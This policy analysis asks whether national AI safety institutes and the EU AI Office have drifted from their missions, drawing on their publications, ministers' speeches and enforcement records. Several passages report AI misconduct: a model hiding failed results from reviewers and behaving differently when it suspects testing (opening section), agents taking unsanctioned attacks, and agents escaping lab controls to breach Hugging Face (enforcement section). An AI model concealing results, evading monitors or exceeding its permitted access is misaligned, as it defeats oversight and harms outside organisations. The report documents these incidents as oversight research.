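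In those tests, GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them. The rate rose to 51% when the model could also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer. This complicates plans to have AI systems supervise one another, because more information would be expected to help the reviewer. In 85% of runs, the model also suspected that it was being tested, so it may behave differently when it does not suspect a test.

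The evidence supports concern about oversight better than it supports a forecast of how fast AI will improve, and the directors' stated uncertainty seems appropriate. For judging drift, the letter's subject matters more than the accuracy of the forecast. Loss of control was one of the institute's four priorities in 2023, and three years later its directors chose to warn the prime minister about it. He asked the institute to publish the letter, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

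### Which of these would a security agency have produced?

The cyber range is weak evidence of drift. A pure security agency, concerned only with threats from criminals, terrorists and hostile states, would certainly have built it, but so would an institute faithful to its 2023 priorities. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC helped to design the series and, after the result, told organisations to reassess their resilience.

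A security agency would also have produced the Trends Report's chapters on cyber attacks, biology and chemistry, although it might have kept them secret. It would have had little reason to ask people about emotional support. It might have studied persuasion because of foreign propaganda, but it probably wouldn't have published a general study of how chatbots change political opinions. The institute's 2026 posts on sycophancy (the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users) and on whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked are even less like a security agency's work.

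Alignment research is harder to classify. Few security agencies would have funded 60 alignment projects in 2024, but by October 2026, when the British government was funding the National Agentic Security Unit, loss of control had become a security subject. The letter and the Alignment Project therefore show only that the institute kept working on this risk. The research on voters, sycophancy and emotional support is better evidence that it still serves purposes beyond security.

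The AI Security Institute has also disclosed a failure in its own testing. According to its incident report, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber test in 2026. In October it published an analysis of why the model, Mythos 5, had attempted an unauthorised attack. An intelligence agency would probably have reported such an incident to ministers and kept it from the public.

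The British publications are therefore weak evidence for the claim that the institute became a security agency in all but its control research. It does little work on societal effects, but that was also true before it was renamed.

### Japan and Korea

Japan's institute has mainly published guidance for others. Its September 2024 guide to evaluating AI safety lists ten things to check, including fairness and inclusion, privacy, and false information. The same month, the institute published a guide to red teaming, in which testers take the attacker's point of view to check whether a system's protections work. It revised the red teaming guide in March 2025, adding a worked example that runs from the first risk scenarios to the final report and uses a system that looks up documents before it answers.

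The range of the Japanese institute's benchmarks has not narrowed to match Takaichi's emphasis on AI security. In May 2026 the institute presented JAI-Trust, a project to build Japanese safety and security benchmarks. Four of the project's eight groups deal with bias, risks from conversations with AI, false information and risks in particular fields. The other four deal with jailbreaks, information leaks, AI agents and security.

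The institute has also begun to test models for cyber attack skills. On a test of writing attack code, scored out of 16, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. The institute called the open-weight models' ability "limited". Japan's Cabinet Office had admitted a shortage of people and money in April 2026, so even a modest test is a sign of growing capacity.

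Work on AI adoption makes up a much larger share of the Japanese institute's output than of the British institute's. Since March 2025 the Japanese institute has run pilot projects whose official title refers to safety evaluation "for promoting the use of AI". Its October 2026 plan covers health care, robotics, education and geospatial AI. The pilots also develop evaluation methods, which was one of the institute's founding tasks, and the education work lists emotional dependence on AI among the risks. The pilots would indicate redirection if the institute began to promote products in these fields without publishing ways to test them.

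South Korea's institute has published less material that an observer could code. Its main recent output is an agreement with OpenAI, which the science ministry announced on 17 June 2026. The agreement covers both security and safety, although the headline of IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) mentions only security. The institute and OpenAI will work on a global framework for evaluating AI security and exchange technical information to develop safety tests that reflect the Korean language and Korean society. The United States, Britain and Japan already had agreements with the company.

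The agreement stays unassigned under the coding scheme because neither part names a particular risk. It is also a plan rather than a result, and the two sides still had to settle the details. The Korean institute has only six evaluators, so it may struggle to do its share.

About 30 researchers and engineers from the Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026. The Korean institute presented its policy research, model evaluations, and red teaming that uses images or sound in addition to text. The Japanese institute presented JAI-Trust and the pilot projects. They also discussed how to test models in different languages and cultures, which is only loosely connected to national security. The institutes announced no joint tests and signed no agreement, so the workshop is better evidence of their shared interests than of their capacity.

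### Singapore, France and the AI Office

Singapore's institute has done some of its most visible work with other governments. In a joint exercise with results published in July 2025, it led tests of whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, while Britain's institute led the cybersecurity tests. France also took part. The choice of subjects is weak evidence of a participating country's own priorities, because the participants chose them together. To check for mission drift in France, an observer would have to classify the publications of all four INESIA members and exclude any they would have published without INESIA.

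The AI Office's main safety publication is the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Independent experts drafted it in a process that the office ran. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety and security chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

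The drafts show a change much like the British one. The first, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks. The third, in March 2025, made it optional, and the final code leaves it out of its four main risks. Signatories must still consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, so the subject has lost priority but remains in the code. Because the code was narrowed while experts were still writing it, the change is weak evidence of drift in the office itself.

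The AI Act also deals with discrimination through separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. These rules impose legal duties, so they are a better answer to the loss of bias work than the one the British government gave in 2025. But the Digital Omnibus has postponed them, so for now the EU has less protection against biased systems than the act originally provided for.

### What the counts miss

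Publication counts omit secret work, and this affects some risks much more than others. The AI Security Institute left its work on dual-use science, including chemistry and biology, out of its public research agenda because the work is sensitive. Its blog has only two posts on chemical and biological risks, but Beaumont reported that tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities. Security work is therefore probably a larger share of the institute's activity than of its blog. A move toward classified work could even make the blog look less focused on security, because the remaining posts would cover other topics.

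Publications also appear months after the decisions behind them. A study with 76,977 participants takes a long time to design, run and get through peer review, so the persuasion paper of December 2025 is weak evidence of what managers wanted that month. If the institute closed its human influence team, finished papers could keep appearing for a year. Job advertisements and calls for grant applications would probably reveal the closure sooner.

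Counting outputs treats large and small ones alike. A November 2025 post by the UK AISI (2025) introduced ten conference papers, but it counts once, the same as a short notice about a partnership. Counting research papers and weighting them by the number of staff authors would give a better estimate of effort, though it would still miss the tests that companies receive in confidence.

Influence is even harder to measure, because a count of posts gives each one the same weight. The letter to Burnham, which falls just outside the sample, would have added one post to the loss of control category, just as the post on how the institute's engineers used AI to look for configuration mistakes in their own cloud platform added one to cyber.

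## What do ministers' speeches and instructions show?

Ministers mention AI safety bodies in speeches, ask them for particular work, give them formal instructions, and move responsibility for them to other departments. These actions differ greatly as evidence of mission drift, though commentators often treat them all as "political direction".

A speech is weak evidence of what a body does, because it takes little effort and ministers tailor it to their audience. The same minister will talk about threats at a defence conference and growth at a start-up fair, whether or not the institute's work changes. A request for a piece of work is better evidence, since it names a product and others can check whether it appears. Formal instructions and transfers of responsibility are the strongest evidence, because they settle what civil servants have to do and who directs them. But an instruction can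 order work that is already under way, so it shows a change only if the task is new.

One speech can contain all of these, so an observer has to classify each sentence separately. For each sentence that gives the body a task, the observer looks for public traces of the work before and after the speech, such as a new team, a job advertisement, a grant call or a publication. If traces appear only afterwards, the minister probably changed the body's tasks. If they also appear before the speech, the minister was describing existing work. If nothing has appeared after a year or so, the sentence was probably rhetoric, unless the work is secret.

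### Kyle in Munich

Technology secretary Peter Kyle announced the UK institute's new name on 14 February 2025 in a speech published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He spoke at length about state-sponsored hackers, deepfake fraud and weapons. He also said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could "undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". The press release of the same day did not mention loss of control, which led some critics to think that the institute had dropped the subject. The speech shows that it was still part of the institute's work on the day of the renaming, and Kyle repeated the point to Parliament ten days later.

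Kyle gave the institute work to do in two passages of his speech. He said he had instructed it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and he launched the criminal misuse team. Ten days later he set out both in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee.

The instruction on testing seems to have changed the AI Security Institute's work. In late 2024, according to its list of posts, the institute published pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both American and closed. In July 2026, seventeen months after the instruction, it published a comparison that included the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and a joint assessment with its American counterpart, CAISI, of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The comparison draws on measurements from most of 2025,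 so the testing probably started much earlier. In a television interview about the renaming, reported by Brooksl, Kyle said the institute was "now starting to test models from around the world", so the new work began at about the same time as the instruction.

Kyle told the Munich audience that the government could not discuss the results publicly and would share them with allies, but the institute has since published at least some of them. This eases the worry that it would stop informing the public, though it may be holding back other results.

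The crime team is an even clearer case. The institute's blog had no posts on fraud or child sexual abuse images before February 2025. By early July, it had a post on how AI might enable future crimes. A post on abuse images followed in December, and in early 2026 the institute published a method for measuring how much models help with fraud and cybercrime.

By contrast, the security theme of the Munich speech predicted little about the institute's output. Over the following year, the institute's blog carried more posts on control, oversight and misaligned models than on cyber attacks, although its Trends Report did cover models' cyber abilities. Kyle's reason for the new name, given in the interview, would explain this. He said he had spent six or seven months seeing the institute's work on chemical and biological dangers and wanted to be honest about "the work we're actually doing". On that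 account, the new name described existing work and was never meant to redirect it. The account is self-serving, since it spared him from defending a change of mission, but it fits the publications fairly well. It does not explain the two instructions, which did add work.

### Narayan and technical standards

On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The first four inspectors were responsible for thousands of mills. Narayan did not, however, give the institute any power to inspect.

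He did say that the institute would take "a significant role in shaping our collective understanding of technical standards". Almost any publication could satisfy that wording. More usefully, he then promised an initial view of the areas needing progress that same afternoon. The institute's post list has an entry for that day on the technical practices that the most advanced AI developers most urgently need and how the institute would help develop them.

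The next day Britain and Canada renewed the partnership between their institutes, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists technical standards among its subjects. Twelve days after the speech, the Treasury named standards as one use of the institute's extra £120 million. At the end of November the prime minister gave the institute until the next G20 meeting in Miami to publish details of new international standards.

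Staff must have written the October post before Narayan spoke, so the speech announced a decision already made. Some of the work was older still. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of institutes, including those of Japan, Korea, Singapore, France and the EU, completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. That guidance was about how to evaluate AI systems, whereas the October post is about how companies should develop them. The institute had already advised developers, for instance on testing their safeguards, but a standing role in standards goes further.

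The institute therefore gained a new task after the speech and kept its old ones, which looks like layering. The new task is not a redirection, because standards for safe development fit the founding aim of reducing the danger from advanced AI. It could still narrow the institute's work if the evaluators have to write the standards and nobody takes over their evaluations.

Narayan's speech coincided with a request for the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre to examine how the state should respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office also promised to look at how to identify and report near misses, but did not make the institute responsible for that. A published response plan, or an exercise based on one, would show that the request had led to action.

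### Burnham and human control

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The institute was already researching loss of control, although his statement could look like a return from security to safety after Kyle's emphasis on criminals and hostile states. In February 2026 an MP or peer had asked how the government was preparing for loss of control. Narayan cited the institute's research in his March answer, recorded by Westminster Brief, and by then the institute had published several studies on the subject.

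The order of events suggests that the institute influenced the prime minister, rather than the other way round. Its directors wrote to him on 29 November about the growing risks, and he spoke the next day. The Prime Minister's Office said his view that AI development might soon involve little or no human participation came from his conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies. A politician's speech repeating a body's warning is evidence that the body has influence, but very weak evidence of whether politicians are steering the body.

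Burnham did make some specific requests that are easy to check, including the standards deadline and the publication of the institute's letter, which the government released that afternoon. His offer to share the institute's expertise with other countries is harder to assess, because the institute already had agreements with several governments, including one with Australia's institute from May 2026. If the offer led to tests for governments outside Britain's usual alliances, it would widen the group the institute serves, which Kyle's talk of "allies" had seemed to narrow. Burnham also offered companies independent evaluation of their models, but did not require them to accept it.

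### Who directs the UK institute?

Burnham's government changed the AI Security Institute's place in Whitehall before it changed any of the institute's tasks. On 21 July 2026 ministers announced in a written statement that they would create an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, led by the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo. Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, traced the idea to a 2024 recommendation by a commission of the Institute for Government, a think tank. The plan was thus for the centre of government as a whole, and probably nobody designed it to change the AI Security Institute's mission.

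The new office took over responsibility for the institute and also houses a new AI Taskforce. The Taskforce's remit is to transform public services and unlock growth, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The Taskforce reports to Romeo and Narayan, while its chair, the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister.

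| | Before July 2026 | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institute's department | DSIT | Cabinet Office, in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| Senior official above its director | Ollie Ilott, interim director general for AI | Not named in the announcements |
| Lead on AI opportunities and adoption | Ilott's group in DSIT | AI Taskforce, led by Ilott |
| AI minister | Narayan, a junior minister | Narayan, who now attends Cabinet |
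| Cyber security minister | In DSIT | In the culture and business departments |
| Online safety and disinformation | DSIT | Culture department |
| AI growth, innovation and infrastructure policy | DSIT | Partly the business department |

The Cabinet Office announced that the institute and the Taskforce would share an office, but it did not place the institute under the Taskforce. It described the Taskforce's "fundamental purpose" as directing and implementing the government's AI strategy, which could easily include the institute. Because the announcement covered only the shared office, the Taskforce's purpose is weak evidence that the institute is being redirected toward industry.

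It is also not new for one official to oversee both growth and testing. Ilott's official biography at DSIT, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists AI opportunities and the institute among his responsibilities from August 2025. According to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026), he has now moved to the growth side. A published organisation chart would show whether the institute's director still answers to him. If so, the line of command has hardly changed. If the director now answers to Romeo or someone else, the institute is further from the people promoting AI than it was in DSIT.

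The institute also had a route to the prime minister before the move. Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, became his adviser in August 2025, and the government said she would report directly to him and to the technology secretary (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*). She now has an advisory post in both the institute and the Taskforce, which links the two bodies but gives neither authority over the other.

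The break-up of DSIT separated the institute from several parts of its old department. The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026) reported that the cyber security minister, Liz Lloyd, went to the culture department and kept a second job in the business department. A government determined to make the institute part of its cyber security apparatus would have had reason to keep the minister and the institute in the same department. The business department kept policy on AI growth, innovation and infrastructure, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026), so some of the pressure to help industry now comes from outside the institute's department.

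The change matters more for bias. Kyle (2025) answered critics by saying that "my Department" dealt with bias through other programmes, but that department, DSIT, no longer exists. In its fact sheet on the reorganisation, the UK government assigned online safety and disinformation to the culture department but did not mention the bias programmes. Seven weeks later it told MPs that a small number of DSIT's policy areas had still not been permanently assigned to a department. There is no sign that bias was one of them, but someone should be able to name the team that now does this work.

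Ministers have mostly explained the reorganisation in terms of growth. Asked whether it reflected a choice to concentrate on fewer fields of technology, a minister named Anderson replied that the government's priority was for technology to "fuel economic growth", Computer Weekly reported. But the new tasks that ministers announced for the institute between July and the end of November concerned standards, incidents involving AI agents and international cooperation on safety, and none was to help a company grow. The transfer changed who can give the institute orders. Those orders have so far been about safety, but that could change with Burnham's new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair and which will cover both opportunities and risks.

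### The EU: one commissioner, two messages

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for digital policy, wants simpler rules so that European companies can compete, and also defends the AI Office's ability to enforce the AI Act. A critic could cite her speeches on competitiveness as evidence that the office is becoming more lenient, and a supporter could respond with her figures on its safety staff.

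Her words have less direct effect on the AI Office than a British minister's have on the UK institute, because legislation requires the office to enforce the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus, which brought simplification to the office, added to its tasks and powers, although one would have expected fewer duties from the talk of simplification.

Virkkunen's June 2026 figures on the office's staff only described its existing capacity. The Commission's recruitment call for enforcement staff is better evidence of its intentions. Her priorities could most easily affect the office through its directorate's annual management plan. If that plan set firm targets for helping start-ups but none for investigations, it would be a much more serious sign of mission drift than a speech about red tape.

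### Korea: domestic models and a missing task

On 31 August 2026, Ha Jung-woo gave his first press conference as standing vice chairman of South Korea's presidential council on AI strategy, which decides the direction of the government's AI policy. Ha holds ministerial rank and used to head AI research at the internet company Naver's cloud business. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that he argued South Korea must keep the ability to build frontier models itself. He cited an American export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, which had spread fears that governments would treat the best models as strategic assets.

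South Korea already has a programme for this, the national foundation model project, which supports models built with domestic technology. It faces questions about whether the models are being evaluated properly, how the country will use the winning models, and whether they can compete. Ha wanted to review the project and said experts on his council could identify its shortcomings.

Nam reported no task for the Korean institute in the project, and Ha proposed to use the council's own experts, even though evaluation is the institute's job. Ha's remarks are therefore evidence of the government's industrial policy, not of a change in the institute. An assignment would more likely come from the science minister, who has the power under the AI Basic Act to run the institute, and it might appear in the project's selection rules or in a testing contract. The science ministry's June agreement between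 the institute and OpenAI commits the institute to joint work on safety tests, so it is better evidence of the institute's future tasks than Ha's press conference.

If the institute is assigned to test Korean models, checking whether they help people make weapons or deceive their users would fall within the act's list of tasks. Scoring them to decide which company should get public money would serve a different purpose, and would be redirection if it became a lasting part of the institute's work. Even testing that falls within the act could displace other testing. The institute had six technical evaluators in September 2026, so assigning two of them to domestic models would use a third of its evaluation staff.

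### Japan: an order that outran the staff

In December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi instructed her ministers to expand the Japanese institute toward 200 people. Japan's AI law had created a headquarters, made up of the cabinet and chaired by the prime minister, to draft the national AI plan. The first plan, adopted that December, also called for a stronger institute. Neither the instruction nor the plan removed any of the institute's existing subjects.

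Some new tasks followed. In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend officials to the institute, including three for security work it had not been doing. The institute has since tested models' ability to carry out cyber attacks. It has also continued its older work on bias and false information.

Staff numbers have changed much more slowly, with no sign of growth by April. The roadmap sets a goal of 60 people by March 2027, which will be the first real test of how much of the prime minister's instruction the ministries have carried out.

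## What do enforcement powers and access to models show?

Ministers can give a safety body more work, but they can't make an AI company cooperate with it unless a law lets them. An institute that issues no fines because it has no legal power to do so is therefore keeping to its remit. A lack of enforcement is evidence of drift only if the body has enforcement powers, has had time to use them and has encountered cases that call for them.

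| Body | Powers over AI developers | What an absence of enforcement would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Office | Information requests, model evaluations, corrective measures and fines, since 2 August 2026 | Possible drift, once the office has had time to act |
| Korean institute | None; the science minister holds the powers | Nothing about the institute, and little about the ministry before 2027 |
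| Japanese institute | None; the government can investigate and advise | Nothing, because the AI law has no penalties |
| Institutes of Britain, Germany, France, Singapore and India | None | Nothing; a loss of access to models would be more informative |

Some of the EU's rules are also too new to judge or do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The ban on systems that make sexually explicit images of people without their consent applies only from 2 December 2026.

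### The EU's first four months

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrective measures or fine anyone until 2 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes supervision during that year as very cooperative. The AI Office had no way to compel anyone at the time, so this cooperation does not necessarily show that it was going easy on industry. Pisonero Hernández reported that Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in June that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August.

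The Commission prepared for that date. On 20 July it adopted rules for running proceedings and evaluating models, including how its testers would get access to them, according to the law firm Sorainen. It opened one online tool for complaints, another for whistleblowers at AI companies, and a channel for firms that build products on other companies' models. It also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, as lead scientific adviser, a post that had been empty in autumn 2025. Abate's duties include innovation and adoption as well as testing, so it would be useful to know how he divides his time. The complaint tools prove little until the office acts on a complaint, because a body could set them up just to look active.

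The Commission's powers are considerable. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information and documents, access models for evaluation, and order companies to correct faults or reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing an information request, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

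The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 22 days after its powers took effect. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to a Commission spokesman cited in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The questions concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the act's term for risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models, had to answer extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reported many requests about copyright. Copyright falls outside national security, so these requests are evidence that the office had not narrowed its work to that area.

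The Commission did not write to every provider. Virkkunen explained that it had already been in close dialogue with some developers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This exception could let favoured companies avoid formal scrutiny for as long as the dialogue continued.

The AI Office's response to incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic counts against that suspicion. AI agents from both companies had entered the systems of outside organisations during tests. ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that the Commission was discussing the incidents informally with the companies by 1 August. Both then handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and used its powers to send formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’*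 (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

The requests to the two companies became public on 14 October, though the office may have sent them earlier. In a speech in Dublin that day, Virkkunen confirmed that the office had asked developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, but she did not name any company. Five days earlier, the office's scientific panel of 60 independent experts had held a special meeting on incidents involving loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The experts also discussed AI systems that improve themselves and whether people can still monitor what models do.

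On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, then, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company or fined them.

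### Does the AI Act cover an escape from a test?

The Commission may lack the authority to punish OpenAI and Anthropic for incidents in which their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations during tests. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that during cyber tests in July, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. More than 700 agents escaped OpenAI's internal controls, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the models connected to the internet.

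Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers conclude that the act does not apply, because both companies were testing when the agents escaped. Commission officials think the exemption stops protecting a company once its escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. Virkkunen has said that existing AI legislation can deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*.

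The text of the act offers some support for each side. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its sale or use. That wording would have little purpose if everything before the sale were exempt. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which fits this reading. The lawyers can reply that Article 2(8) limits the whole act, including Article 55.

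Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. An agent that breaks out by accident doesn't fit that definition well.

Whether the exemption applies may depend on the model. One of the three models Anthropic tested was an unreleased internal model, which falls most clearly under the exemption. The other two were Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. If Anthropic was already selling either of them in the EU when it ran the tests, it would be harder to argue that the testing came before the model reached the market.

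Because of this dispute, a failure to punish the companies would not necessarily show drift. If the Commission closed the cases because its lawyers or a court decided that the act does not cover internal tests, the fault would lie with the legislation, which legislators could then amend. If the Commission won the legal argument, found infringements and still took no action, that would be much better evidence of drift.

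### From informal contact to penalty

A regulator has many options between doing nothing and imposing a fine. An observer can record the most serious step the regulator has taken and how long it took to reach that step.

| Step | What it means for the company | AI Office's record to 6 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informal contact | It answers if it wants to | Talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August |
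| Formal information request | It risks a fine if it refuses | More than 30 companies in August; OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
| Compulsory evaluation | It must give testers access to a model | None announced |
| Formal proceeding | The Commission investigates a suspected infringement | In preparation, according to Bloomberg |
| Corrective order | It must fix, restrict or withdraw a model | None announced |
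| Fine | It pays up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None announced |

The steps don't have to happen in order, since a company that refuses to answer can face a fine without any evaluation of its models. The office reached the second step in about three weeks and was still there about three and a half months later, in early December.

The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that this pace is normal. The same directorate enforces that law and the AI Act. The largest platforms had to comply with the Digital Services Act from late August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal proceeding that December, against the social network X, and fined the company two years later. By that standard, a first AI Act proceeding in December 2026 or January 2027 would be on time, and a first fine before the end of 2028 would be fairly quick.

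*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission faced criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The complaint about pace is weak so far, but the one about resources is stronger, because about 70 people in two units have to read replies from more than 30 companies while preparing two investigations. If the office goes no further than information requests for another year or two, the reason could be a shortage of investigators rather than a lack of will.

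How the office responds to unsatisfactory answers is a better test of mission drift than the number of fines. It has already moved once from voluntary documents to formal requests. Returning to informal talks after evasive replies to those requests would be a worrying sign, even if the office kept every case open.

### Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act gives enforcement powers to the science minister rather than to the institute. In CSET's translation, the minister can demand documents from a company, send officials to investigate a suspected violation, and order the company to stop or correct it. The act allows fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for failing to tell users they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, or disobeying a corrective order.

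Developers of the most powerful systems must identify and reduce risks, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the minister. Under the act, a developer that breaks these duties can be fined only if it then ignores an order from the minister. The fine would be trivial for a company that can afford to train such a system. Publicity and the order itself would probably do more to change its behaviour.

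When the act took effect in January 2026, the ministry promised a grace period on fines of at least a year and planned to investigate only serious cases, so an absence of fines in 2026 was announced policy. Repeated extensions of the grace period would be some evidence of the government's priorities, but still little evidence about the institute. The institute's role would become visible if the ministry asked it to check the risk assessments that developers submit, though it has too few evaluators to check many.

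Japan's 2025 AI law contains no fines. It directs the government to study cases in which improper uses of AI have harmed people's rights, and to give companies guidance and advice based on what it finds. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the law sets no penalty if they don't. The government can still publicise its findings, and authorities can apply older laws on crime, privacy and copyright to AI companies.

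Japan's closest equivalent to an enforcement record would be a list of the government's studies of AI incidents and the advice that followed. If the government published several studies one year and none the next, despite new incidents, the drop would deserve an explanation. It would be evidence about the ministries rather than the AI safety institute, unless the ministries had relied on the institute for technical analysis.

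### Britain's loss of access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the UK institute relies on developers' goodwill and only legislation could change this. Its access to unreleased models is therefore the closest British equivalent to a regulator's powers. Access before release is especially valuable because the developer can still fix what the testers find.

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to a set of American organisations, without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The company said it was working with the US government to widen access. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra the same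 week, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), so the problem seemed at that stage to be limited to one company.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cyber policy. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the official reason was that the administration wanted to be sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model", "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report the next day.

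A government can reasonably want to repair its own systems before others learn how a new model could attack them. But the request made the institute wait for the American review, and the American government controlled how long that took. If the review lasted until release day, the institute would lose its chance to influence the model, even though nobody had formally banned it from testing.

| Model | Release in September 2026 | Position of the UK institute |
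| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early in the month | Tested it |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Early in the month, to US organisations only | Did not receive it before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Affected by the White House request, according to Kelly |

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) is the source for the details on the three later models. Astra is the only one of the five models in the table that the institute is known to have tested before release.

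The White House reversed its decision in October. The Telegraph reported the news on 11 October, followed by the Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the reversal restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that it followed private lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister.

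Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was longer for Anthropic's most powerful model, Mythos 5.1, which came out at least five weeks before the reported reversal. By then it was too late for the institute to test the model before release.

### Capacity loss without a new remit

For a time, the institute could not do some of its most important work on new American models. The British government had not chosen this and had to lobby to undo it. Someone who checked only the institute's documents, budget and staff in September 2026 would have missed the problem.

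The episode was a temporary loss of capacity, too short to count as mission drift. The institute later tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, which would hardly have been possible without OpenAI's help, so cooperation with OpenAI had resumed. A published test of a new, unreleased Anthropic model would be similar evidence that cooperation with Anthropic had resumed.

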